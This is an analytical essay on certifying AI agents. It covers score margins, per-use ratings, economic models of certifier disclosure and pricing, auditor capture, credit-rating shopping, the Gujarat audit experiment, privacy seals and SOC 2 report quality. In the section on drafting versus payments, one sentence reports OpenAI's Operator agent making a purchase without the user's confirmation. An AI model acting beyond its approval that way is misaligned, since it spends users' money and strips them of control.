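*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes a certificate like the calibration certificate that comes with a measuring instrument. It would give the score, its margin of error, the model and test sample, and a date by which someone should repeat the measurement. Each buyer would then apply its own threshold. Suppose an agent follows the rules in 94% of test tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 91% to 97%. A buyer that requires 90% can let the agent act alone. A buyer that requires 95% can't tell whether the agent is good enough, so it would have a person approve the agent's work. The proposed certificate is machine-readable, so the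 buyer's software could make this check before handing over a task.

The margin of error matters because an exact score can look more precise than the test behind it. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 17 points apart. Broad grades would have hidden that meaningless difference unless the scores fell on either side of a grade boundary.

A pass mark also rewards sellers only for improvements that take an agent from failing to passing. If the pass mark is 80, a seller whose agent scores 50 gains nothing by raising it to 70, and one whose agent scores 81 gains nothing by raising it to 95. Exact scores reward both improvements, though sellers may improve little beyond what the test measures. Coarse grades can sometimes motivate more effort than exact scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite work by Dubey and Geanakoplos in which letter grades make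 students who care about status compete for a limited number of top grades.

### Safe for drafting, unsafe for payments

Agents add a further difficulty because one pass can cover several kinds of quality. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures four: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with faults and reworded requests, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. Tests of 15 models on two sets of tasks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper's overall score averages the first three measures but excludes the fourth, which it calls safety, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

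Even a separate safety score can hide from buyers how severe an agent's rule breaches are. Rabanser and colleagues calculate theirs by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor breach counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with minor breaches in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with severe breaches in 1% of tasks. Their method also reports frequency and severity separately, so a certifier could publish both.

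Suppose an agent drafts letters and pays invoices. It makes a mistake in 3% of its drafts, and a person who reads each draft before sending it needs about $2 worth of time to fix a bad one, so mistakes cost about 6 cents per draft. The agent also sends 0.5% of its payments to the wrong account. If the average payment is $2,000 and the money can't be recovered, these mistakes cost $10 per payment. Most buyers should therefore use the agent only for drafts, even though it is more accurate with payments. A certifier that averaged the two accuracy rates would get 98.25% and might well pass the agent for everything. One that failed the whole agent would put off buyers who only wanted letters. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case of an unwanted payment, in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

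A certificate should report a separate result for each use. An agent might pass for drafting but fail for payments, or pass for payments only when a person approves each one. The certificate would tie each result to particular tools and permissions, so a seller couldn't advertise the drafting result to a buyer who wanted the agent to handle money.

If the certifier still wants one overall grade, it can use the lowest of its separate ratings, so that good work in one area doesn't hide bad work in another. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment that does this, rating each stage of an AI system's life cycle from 1 to 4. A 1 means that the assessors did not get enough access to judge, and a 2 means that the system falls short of baseline expectations, so buyers can tell missing evidence from evidence of a problem. But a system with one 2 and otherwise perfect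 ratings gets the same overall grade as one rated 2 throughout, so buyers need the separate ratings to tell them apart.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's case for coarse grades is also weaker when an agent must meet every requirement. Their quality measure can be a weighted score of several attributes, but they caution in their 2014 draft that the model doesn't suit cases where failing on any one attribute means failing overall, as with tests for hazardous chemicals. One such requirement is that an agent must never pay a newly changed bank account without approval. A pass or fail still suits this rule well, for the simpler reason that no buyer would want an agent that followed it only most of the time.

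### A short grade backed by a full report

Certificates for agents already come with more detail than the public sees. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a company that completes the process receives a certificate, a badge for its website and an audit report with evaluation results. Sensiba, an audit firm, writes such reports and sends them to AIUC, which issues the certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an assessment begins by deciding which of a company's agents to cover, usually starting with the riskiest. Buyers therefore need the report, or at least a public statement of scope, to know whether the badge covers the agent they are considering.

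This arrangement can keep some of the benefit of each form. In the example where agents are worth $0 to $100, a certificate costs $40 and an agent passes if it is worth more than $50, suppose some buyers read the full report and pay exactly what the agent is worth. The rest see only the pass and pay $75, and the seller gets the average price across all buyers. A seller at the pass mark will still apply as long as no more than 40% of buyers read the report. If more do, sellers just above the pass mark start to drop out, as they would with exact scores. If the certificate costs $20, every buyer can read the report and all sellers above the pass mark will still apply.

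Certifiers can therefore be most open about agents with many customers, because the cost per sale is small. For a specialised agent with a few hundred customers, sellers may accept no more than a public pass for each use, with the full report available to serious buyers. The certifier should provide the report, since a seller could leave out the worst pages. This arrangement puts small buyers at a disadvantage, because few of them have anyone who can interpret a long audit report. The public part therefore needs to include the facts that would change their decision: the uses covered, the agent's version, the date, and any severe failures.

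A regulator that makes certification compulsory doesn't have to attract applicants, so it can require sellers to publish exact results, as the American government does for the energy use of large appliances.

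## How much will a certifier with no rivals reveal?

A certifier that wants to inform buyers may publish only a pass because exact scores would deter too many sellers. A certifier that wants profit and has no competitors may prefer to reveal even less. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

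In Lizzeri's model, the certifier first announces a fee and a disclosure rule for what it will publish about each product it tests. Sellers, who know the quality of their products, then decide whether to apply. Buyers see the rule and any certificate, draw conclusions about quality if there is no certificate, and pay what they expect the product to be worth.

### Selling a certificate that reads only "tested"

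Suppose agents' values to a buyer are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and agents cost nothing to supply. (In units of $100, quality runs from 0 to 1.) The certifier can measure quality exactly and at no cost, but its certificate shows only that an agent was tested. Buyers assume that an untested agent is worthless.

If every seller applies, a certified agent is worth $50 on average, so buyers pay $50 for one. A seller without a certificate gets nothing. Every seller will therefore pay up to $50 for the certificate, whether its agent is worth $5 or $95. The certifier collects the whole value of the market, and buyers learn nothing.

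Now suppose the certifier publishes exact scores for a fee *f*. As before, only sellers with quality above twice the cost of proof, or 2*f*, apply. The certifier's revenue per seller in the market is *f*(1 − 2*f*), which peaks at 1/8, or $12.50, when *f* is 1/4. That is a quarter of what it earned by revealing nothing.

A pass mark reveals only part of what the certifier knows. With a pass mark of $20, certified agents are worth $60 on average and the rest are worth $10, so sellers whose agents pass will pay up to the $50 difference for certification. The difference is $50 wherever the certifier puts the mark, so a stricter mark only reduces the number of customers the certifier has.

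| What the certificate shows | Most profitable fee | Sellers who apply, out of 100 | Certifier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tested" | $50 | 100 | $5,000 |
| Worth more than $20 | $50 | 80 | $4,000 |
| Worth more than $50 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| Exact score | $25 | 50 | $1,250 |

### What buyers must believe about untested agents

The "tested" certificate is valuable only because buyers think badly of agents without it. Celik and Strausz (2026) point out in *Informative Certification* that this suspicion can be correct. The seller of a completely worthless agent gains nothing by applying, so if only that seller stays out, buyers are right to treat an untested agent as worthless.

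But the suspicion is also self-fulfilling. If no seller bought the "tested" certificate, untested agents would be worth $50 on average. A seller who paid for one would gain nothing unless buyers took it as a sign of above-average quality, and the test would give them no reason to. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, note that the uninformative outcome is nevertheless the only one in Lizzeri's full model, where the certifier can choose any disclosure rule but cannot vary its fee with the result. Asseyer and Weksler describe work by Ali, Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel in which sellers do not know their own quality and the certifier must plan for the outcome that is worst for it. In that case, the certifier does best by publishing noisy scores on a continuous scale.

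The uninformative certificate also stops selling if some sellers don't apply for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose a tenth of sellers, good and bad alike, have never heard of the certifier. If all the others apply, untested agents are worth $50 on average, the same as tested ones, so no seller would pay for the certificate. The certifier then has to reveal something. If it uses a pass mark and keeps failures secret, its most profitable mark is about $24, with a fee of about $38, and it earns about $26 per seller in the market.

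If nine-tenths of sellers are missing, the most profitable mark rises to about $49. A profit-seeking certifier in a new market therefore has reason to set a fairly demanding standard, then lower it as certificates become common and buyers grow more suspicious of uncertified agents.

### Keeping out products that nobody should buy

In the example so far, every agent is worth buying, so information only changes who gets the money. Suppose instead that agents' values are spread evenly from −$50 to $100, because the worst do more harm than good. An uninformative certificate would sell for $25, the average value. If the certifier passes only agents worth more than $0, two-thirds of sellers pass, their agents are worth $50 on average, and nobody buys the others. The certifier can charge $50 for each certificate, so it earns $33 per seller in the market.

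The certifier has no reason to raise the pass mark. Raising it to $20 would exclude some useful agents and cut the certifier's revenue to $32. The lower pass mark is Lizzeri's minimal standard. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) quotes Lizzeri as writing that the certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior". This standard protects buyers from harmful products, but they still can't tell an agent worth $5 from one worth $95.

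### Charging by result

The certifier withholds information partly because it charges every seller the same fee. If it charged a flat $50 and published exact scores, the seller of a $30 agent would not apply. Pollrich and Strausz show that a certifier able to vary its fee with the result could publish exact scores and earn just as much. In the first example, where buyers treat untested agents as worthless, it could charge $30 to certify a $30 agent and $90 to certify a $90 agent. It would still collect $50 on average, as it did with the uninformative certificate, and buyers would learn what each agent is worth.

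Regulators distrust such fees because a certifier that earns more from good grades has a reason to give too many of them. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reform proposals called for credit rating agencies to charge flat fees in advance. Pollrich and Strausz assume an honest certifier, so their model leaves out the benefit of such rules, but it shows a drawback. A profit-seeking certifier limited to flat fees will publish coarser results, because it has to group good and bad sellers together so that all of them are willing to pay the same fee.

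### When sellers choose their quality

A certifier can't make money from an uninformative certificate if sellers choose how good to make their agents. Good agents cost more to make, so a seller who gets the same certificate either way would make the cheapest one it could. Buyers would expect this and pay nothing for the agent, so sellers would have no reason to pay for the certificate.

Albano and Lizzeri (1997), in *A monopolistic market for certification*, study a certifier with no rivals. It has to reveal enough to make quality worthwhile for sellers to produce, but they still produce less than they would if buyers could see quality directly. This is because the certifier can't tell which sellers have low costs of producing quality, so it sets its fees to discourage them from posing as high-cost sellers. McClure (2015), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, goes through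 the published version's argument step by step.

Suppose half of sellers are skilled and can build an agent worth $100 to buyers for $50, or one worth $50 for $12.50. The rest spend twice as much to build the same quality. If buyers could see quality, skilled sellers would build $100 agents and the others would build $50 agents. If the certifier offers a certificate for each level, the less skilled sellers will pay $25 for the lower one. But a skilled seller could also build a $50 agent, pay the $25 fee and keep $12.50, so the certifier can charge at most $37.50 for the higher certificate. The certifier then earns an average of $31.25 per seller.

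The certifier earns more by cutting the lower standard to $33. Less skilled sellers now build $33 agents for $11 and pay a fee of $22. A skilled seller would keep less than $6 by copying them, so the certifier can raise the fee for the higher certificate to $44. Revenue rises to $33 per seller, but half the sellers now build worse agents.

The certifier can earn the same amount from one flat fee if its reports are noisy. It could charge everyone $33, publish the level two-thirds of the time, and otherwise report only that it has tested the agent. An agent whose report omits the level would fetch $67, the average of the two qualities. The noise costs skilled sellers a little money and earns less skilled ones a little, which has the same effect as charging them different fees. According to McClure, in the general model the chance of a clear report rises with quality. Real certifiers don't randomize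 what they publish, but vague reports could have a similar effect.

### When sellers don't know their own quality

Unlike Lizzeri, Asseyer and Weksler assume that a seller learns its quality only from the test. They also assume that quality affects the seller's costs, for instance because better products cost more to make. Their certifier can maximize its profit by selling the most precise test available and revealing what it finds, but it charges so much that some sellers don't buy the test.

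Suppose agents are again worth between $0 and $100, and supplying one costs 60% of what it is worth. An untested seller expects a cost of $30 and won't sell for less. With exact scores, the certifier could charge $20 and test everyone. It could also charge $24.50, and about 82 of every 100 sellers would buy the test. Either price brings in $2,000 per 100 sellers, but the higher one saves the certifier the cost of 18 tests.

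Sellers will pay the extra $4.50 because leaving some sellers untested makes it possible to hide a bad score. Those who score below $30 don't disclose their scores, and buyers pay $30 for any agent without a disclosed score because they can't tell whether its seller scored low or never took the test. Dye described the same situation, but here the certifier creates it through its pricing.

Now suppose a regulator makes the certificate less precise by requiring exact scores above $60 and a single grade, "below $60", for everything else. Agents with that grade are worth $30 on average, so a seller with a bad result no longer gains by hiding it and won't pay extra for the option to hide it. The certifier's best fee falls to $20 and every seller buys the test. The expected squared error in buyers' estimates falls from 0.030 to 0.018, compared with 0.083 when they have no information. Buyers lose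 detail about the weaker agents but no longer have to guess whether an uncertified agent did badly or was never tested.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen make a different argument for coarse grades, in which a public-spirited certifier uses them to attract sellers who would otherwise find certification too costly. Here a coarse bottom grade removes a private certifier's reason to leave sellers out. Asseyer and Weksler show that a profit-seeking certifier still leaves some sellers out if sellers' own information is vague, but may not if it is precise.

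### Revealing what the seller knows or finding out more

A certifier can pass on information that the seller already has, or it can run tests that also give the seller new information. Celik and Strausz ask how a monopoly certifier would divide its effort between the two. In their model, a product is either good or bad, and the seller knows only the probability that it is good. Information has value because buyers who are more confident in the product use it more.

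In the paper's main example, those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a product that is certainly good is worth $100, one with probability *p* of being good is worth $100 × *p*², so a 50% chance is worth $25 and a 90% chance is worth $81. The certifier earns $25 per seller by selling everyone the same uninformative certificate.

The certifier can do better by selling that certificate at many different prices and publishing what each seller paid. A seller who is 90% sure of its product pays $81, one who is 50% sure pays $25, and buyers take the payment as a measure of the seller's confidence. Sellers gain nothing by paying more to look confident, since buyers raise their offers by exactly the extra amount. The certifier earns $33 on average without running any tests. Sellers end up with nothing whichever price they choose, so they have only a weak reason to choose honestly. Celik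 and Strausz show that adding a small chance of a real test makes honesty strictly better.

A perfect test for every seller would raise the total value of trade to $50, but the certifier wouldn't offer this even if testing were free. A seller who is 50% sure of passing would pay up to $50 for the test. At that fee, a seller who is 90% sure would keep $40, because it is more likely to pass. Selling to doubtful sellers therefore limits what the certifier can charge confident ones. If the certifier sold only a perfect test at a single fee, its best fee would be about $41 and it would earn about $22 per seller. Total value would be about $42, more than the $33 under the scheme the certifier prefers.

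The certifier's choice not to test at all is specific to this example. If buyers get little value from a product unless they are nearly certain that it is good, the certifier does test. For example, when value rises with the fourth power of the probability, a product with a 50% chance of being good is worth only $6. Products whose sellers are at least two-thirds sure they are good then get a perfect test, and the rest, which need testing most, get a less informative one.

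Celik and Strausz assume only two levels of quality and rule out fees that depend on the result, which would let the certifier test everything and charge only for good results. Other changes to Lizzeri's assumptions also lead a monopolist to reveal more. *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* (Quesada and Peyrache, 2003) finds that when buyers dislike risk, the certifier fully reveals quality above a threshold and reveals nothing below it. *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* (Guerra, 2001) finds that the certifier can gain by revealing information when buyers have their own rough estimates of quality.

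### Who pays

Stahl and Strausz compare a certifier that sells to sellers with one that sells to buyers. In both cases the certifier is honest and its test reveals quality exactly. In a simplified version of the lemons example, half of agents are worth $100 and cost $70 to supply, the other half are worth $20 and cost nothing to supply, and tests are free.

If sellers pay, the certifier charges $30 and every good seller buys a certificate. Buyers then know that an agent without one is bad, even though nobody has tested it. All the agents sell, but the certifier takes the good sellers' entire profit.

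If buyers pay for certification, they learn nothing from a missing certificate, because the seller didn't choose whether to get one. Good sellers charge $70, and some bad sellers copy them. Buyers can't check every time, because bad sellers would then stop copying and checking would waste money. In this example, the certifier charges $18.75, 60% of bad sellers ask $70, and buyers check 71% of the agents at that price and buy the rest without knowing their quality. About 21 of every 100 agents go unsold because buyers discover that they are overpriced.

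The certifier also gains from buyers' doubts, since a buyer who is fairly sure of an agent's quality won't pay to check it. Where good products are cheap enough to supply, Stahl and Strausz find that the certifier chooses the price that leaves a buyer as uncertain as possible, with even odds that the product is good. It would still earn more by charging sellers, so it would choose to do that.

This is a point in favour of seller-pays certification, but Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave out capture, the risk that a certifier favours the sellers it depends on for money. They also find that buyer-pays certification can be better for society when a subsidy keeps its price below cost. They give non-profit consumer organisations such as Consumer Reports and Germany's Stiftung Warentest as examples.

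### What happens when a rival arrives

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. If the certifier that charges $50 for a certificate reading "tested" gains a rival that offers exact scores for $10, the seller of a $90 agent keeps nothing with the "tested" certificate and $80 with a score, so it switches. Other good sellers do the same, the average quality of the remaining "tested" agents drops, and buyers stop paying $50 for them. Once the first certifier has lost its customers, every seller with an agent worth more than $20 buys a score, and almost every seller does if competition drives the fee towards zero.

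For this to happen, buyers have to trust the new certifier's scores as much as the old one's. Certifiers may also avoid competing directly. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) presents a model of credit rating in which one certifier sets a high standard and its rival sets the minimum. Competition can also lower standards if sellers can choose the more lenient certifier.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents

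Sellers in Lizzeri's model know exactly how good their products are, while those in Asseyer and Weksler's model know nothing about quality until they take the test. A company selling an AI agent is usually somewhere in between. It knows how the agent did in its own tests and roughly how many customers complain, but it may not know that the agent leaks confidential data once in 10,000 tasks. Celik and Strausz's model comes closest to this situation.

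A certifier that reviews the company's policies and existing test logs mostly confirms what the company already knows. One that runs 30,000 new tasks may find a leak the company didn't know about. If Celik and Strausz are right, a certifier without rivals will do plenty of reviewing but too little new testing, especially for companies that are unsure of their agents. The shortage of testing matters most where an agent is useful only if the buyer can be nearly certain of it, as with payments. These predictions come from theory, and none of these papers tests them on AI agents.

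Lizzeri's uninformative certificate looks less likely for now. Buyers do not treat uncertified agents as worthless, since many are popular even though their developers have published almost nothing about their safety. Sellers can also make an agent worse after certification, so buyers would soon have no reason to value a certificate that revealed nothing. And a certifier can't keep buyers completely uninformed if outsiders can test the same agents and publish the results. Uninformative certificates may become more likely if certification becomes a routine condition of sale, because buyers would then have reason to avoid any agent without a certificate, even one that revealed little.

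Celik and Strausz suggest minimum testing requirements, but warn that these could drive away weaker sellers. Asseyer and Weksler's broad bottom grade might reduce that problem. A regulator could set the number and kind of tasks a certifier must run, while letting it report all the weaker results as a single grade. For an agent that handles payments, however, the regulator would still want to publish any severe failure, because a buyer could lose far more than the agent's price.

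## What keeps certifiers honest when sellers pay them?

The models so far mostly assume that a certifier reports truthfully, even if it chooses to report little. But sellers can capture a certifier that they choose and pay. This can happen without a bribe, for instance when an auditor asks fewer questions so that the client will hire it again.

### What a false pass is worth

In the earlier lemons example, a false pass lets a bad agent sell for $100 instead of $20. A bad seller making 1,000 sales a year would therefore pay up to $80,000 a year for a false pass. A certifier that charges $20,000 for a test costing $5,000 earns $15,000 if it honestly fails the agent, but nothing if the seller expects to fail and doesn't apply.

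Future business can still keep the certifier honest. Suppose it earns $300,000 a year from certifying 20 good agents and values its future profits at four times that, or $1.2 million. If buyers notice that a certified agent is bad, they never trust the certifier again and it loses the $1.2 million. Ten bad sellers paying $80,000 each would bring in only $800,000, so the certifier does better by refusing them.

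Competition between certifiers can weaken this protection, even though it also pushes them to disclose more. If five certifiers split the 20 good sellers at the same fee, each values its future business at $240,000. But all ten bad sellers can go to any certifier that takes bribes, so that certifier could still collect $800,000. If the certifiers also cut their fees to $8,000 to win customers, each one's future business is worth only $48,000, which is less than a single bribe. On this reasoning, buyers may be safer with one expensive certifier than with many cheap ones.

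According to *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013), Roland Strausz found in 2005 that, to resist capture, a certifier that puts little weight on the future has to charge more than an ordinary monopolist would, because a higher fee reduces what sellers will pay for a false certificate.

The earlier example of a monopoly certifier, which publishes exact scores for agents worth between $0 and $100, shows why. At its most profitable fee, $25, uncertified agents also sell for $25, so the seller of a worthless agent would pay up to $75 for a forged score of $100. At a fee of $29, more sellers of decent agents go without a score, so uncertified agents sell for $29 and the forgery is worth only $71. The bribe falls by about 5% and the certifier's honest income by less than 3%, so the certifier has less reason to cheat. At $40, however, income falls by more than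 a third and the bribe by only a fifth, so the certifier has more reason to cheat than at $25.

Pollrich and Wagner find that vague grades also make bribes smaller. In their model, a certifier would earn most by publishing exact quality if bribery were impossible. If the certifier cares less about future earnings, buyers can trust it only when its grades are vague. Suppose half of agents are worth $100 and the rest $20, and the certifier gives the top grade to a random half of the good ones. All other agents get a lower grade and are worth about $47 on average. A bad seller would then pay up to $53 for the top grade, compared with $80 if grades were exact. But the random grading also gives good sellers a reason to bribe the certifier. Still, Pollrich and Wagner warn that banning vague grades could make certification collapse in markets where certifiers earn little.

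Both arguments depend on buyers discovering a product's true quality after using it, and a single buyer may never see a rare fault. If a false pass has only a one-in-twenty chance of being discovered, even the monopolist with $1.2 million at stake expects to lose $60,000 by selling one, less than the $80,000 bribe. Reputation is therefore least effective against hidden faults, which buyers especially need a certifier to find.

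### Credit ratings before 2008

Sellers can also mislead buyers without corrupting any certifier. Before the financial crisis, bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. In a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp, described in *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013), every agency makes an honest estimate, but sellers publish only the ones they like, and buyers take those at face value. This certifier shopping misleads buyers more when agencies make more mistakes.

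Suppose a security is worth $60 and three agencies each estimate its value with a typical error (standard deviation) of $2. If the seller publishes only the highest estimate, the published figure will average about $62. If the security is so complex that the typical error is $20, the published figure will average about $77, or about $85 with six agencies. This may help explain why ratings went so wrong for complicated bundles of loans.

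Issuers also had ways to keep bad ratings private. If an issuer appealed against a rating and lost, it could pay the agency a "break-up fee" and the rating might never appear. Agencies also sold advice on how they would rate a planned deal, so an issuer could walk away before the agency issued a rating. If the agency had predicted a good rating, it would then find it awkward to give a bad one. In June 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, responded by proposing that agencies publish all their ratings and later changes. The 2008 draft of *Fear of Rejection?* quotes the proposal.

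Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold in slices. The team that monitored existing securities was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro combined shopping and deliberate inflation in a 2012 model of the rating industry. In their model, competition can make matters worse because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. Agencies also inflate more in booms, when more investors are trusting and a failure that would damage the agency's reputation is less likely. The market for AI agents shares some features of a boom, including fast growth and many inexperienced buyers.

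### Would publishing rejections help?

One response to certifier shopping is to make certifiers publish every rejection. Farhi and colleagues show that this can leave buyers knowing less. In their model, sellers don't know their own quality. A strict certifier approves only high-quality products, and a lenient one approves anything adequate. Sellers rejected by the strict certifier can try the lenient one later.

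Suppose half of agents are worth $100 and half are worth $40, and a rejected seller loses a tenth of its revenue to the delay. If every seller went straight to the lenient certifier, each would get the average price, $70. When rejections are secret, a seller can do better by trying the strict certifier first. It has an even chance of getting $100 and otherwise gets $63 ($70 less the delay cost), for an expected revenue of $81.50. But every seller has the same incentive, so buyers infer that an agent with the lenient certificate has probably failed the strict test, and they pay only $40 for it. Sellers end up with $68 on average.

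If certifiers have to publish rejections, a seller who tries the strict test can expect only $68, even when every other seller goes straight to the lenient certifier. All sellers therefore choose the lenient certifier and get $70. They are better off, but buyers can no longer tell the $100 agents from the $40 ones.

The result depends on sellers being unsure of their quality and free to avoid the strict certifier. A rule requiring certifiers to publish rejections would work better if a regulator or a large customer also decided which test sellers must take. Without such a rule, certifiers have reason to let sellers hide failures. In 2009 the College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance test, began letting students choose which scores to send to colleges. Critics suspected it feared losing students to the rival ACT, which already allowed this.

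### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to hire private auditors, who measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The plants that polluted most were unlikely to hire an auditor who reported heavy pollution.

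The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test an alternative. They took all 473 plants that had to undergo these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 240 to stay with the old system and 233 to move to a new one. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* compares the two systems.

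| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A common pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Re-checks | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, chosen at random |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

The fixed fee covered the measurements and a modest profit. Auditors knew that someone might repeat their readings, but not when.

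The researchers checked the auditors' readings of six water pollutants and three air pollutants, including sulfur dioxide and particulates, against repeat measurements taken soon afterwards with the same technology and procedures. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading.

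Emissions then fell significantly at plants in the new system, according to Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited*. The researchers attribute the drop to plants expecting the regulator to receive more reliable reports. This shows that honest auditing can improve a product as well as the information about it. But the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, whereas a seller of AI agents might lose only some customers.

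The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment, the common pool and the re-checks all began together at the same plants. The bonus came a year later, so comparing the two years gives some idea of its effect. But auditors had also had a year to learn that the re-checks were real, which could have made them more honest even without the bonus.

Ryan concluded that regulators should assign auditors if they can, because auditors who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient. The regulator later adopted random assignment and preset fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

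### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

Lax checking can also attract bad sellers, as happened with the privacy seals that websites bought to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. Edelman judged each site's trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

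| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so the seal should have made a careful visitor trust a site slightly less. The difference remained after he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can be untrustworthy in more ways.

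TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received from the public since January 2003 required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine, the rival scheme, required applicants to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and to have a good record of handling complaints. Its members did better, although the difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant.

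Both schemes charged the sites they certified similar fees, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine. Seller-pays certification therefore doesn't always produce bad results, and how carefully the certifier checks seems to matter a great deal. But BBBOnLine's careful checking was slow. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants.

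Edelman's measure is open to dispute. TRUSTe's rules mostly covered what a site disclosed in its privacy policy, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. When an early version of the finding appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected it, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Neither figure shows whether the sites that passed were trustworthy, which was the question Edelman asked.

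### Security reports for software companies

Companies that sell AI agents face similar pressures when they buy a SOC 2 report, which many business customers demand before sharing data with a software company. In the report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's safeguards for customer data are well designed and, in the fuller Type II version, whether they worked over a period of months. Sellers often present the report as a certificate, though strictly speaking it isn't one.

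*Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for SOC audits, and that some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of the vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the audit reports, so some send clients to networks of small firms that can. An auditor in such a network depends on both the vendor and the client for work. Terry O'Brien, of the audit firm Schellman, described reports that were identical apart from the client's logo.

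Customers who ask for a certification report often do little to keep the certifier honest. Many companies want a SOC 2 report only because a contract requires one, and a cheap report meets that requirement as well as a careful one unless somebody reads it.

The most serious public accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous article by someone who says they were a client, analyses leaked documents, including 494 SOC 2 reports. The same clumsy sentence about cloud infrastructure appeared in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports stated that auditors could not test the same four safeguards because no relevant events had occurred. If the reports were accurate, none of those clients lost a customer or significantly changed its key staff during the period covered. The article also alleges that draft reports contained the auditor's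 conclusions before clients had described their own systems.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders deny the accusations and call them a smear campaign. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain why companies describe their systems in the same words, but they do less to explain identical test results at 259 companies. Still, no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the matter, and the accuser is anonymous.

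The Delve case remains unproven, but a federal case shows how far a seller might go. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026) describes an executive who sought a $10.7 million contract from the agency. Investigators found that he had created an entity as part of a scheme to convince the SEC that his company's data centre had the highest rating for reliability and security. A grand jury indicted him in 2024. Rules about who pays the certifier would not stop a seller from making up a certificate, so buyers also need a way to check that the certifier is real.

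The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) responded to the SOC 2 problem by tightening its peer reviews, in which accountants examine samples of other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short deadlines, should now compare several SOC 2 audits, often about five, from different partners at a firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the audits probably don't meet professional standards. Reviewers need the comparison because a single audit might seem sound on its own.

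### Which remedies have the best evidence

The case for re-checks is the strongest, although the Gujarat experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Assignment and a fixed fee remove an auditor's reason to please the client but don't give it a reason to do the work properly, so someone has to check the results. In the earlier example, a false pass had a 5% chance of being discovered. If a second tester re-checked a fifth of certificates and caught every false one it saw, that chance would rise to 24%. The large certifier's expected loss would then be $288,000, well above the $80,000 bribe.

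Re-checks do less to deter a certifier with little to lose. The small rival, whose future business was worth $48,000, would take the bribe even if discovery were certain. Deterring it would also take a fine, or a bond that it loses if it cheats.

Repeating a test on an AI agent should be easier than revisiting a factory, because a second tester can rerun the same tasks from anywhere. But if the seller updates the agent between tests, an honest first result could look false. The Gujarat re-checks limited this problem by taking place soon after the auditor's visit. A certifier of agents could also require sellers to keep the tested version available until the re-check is over.

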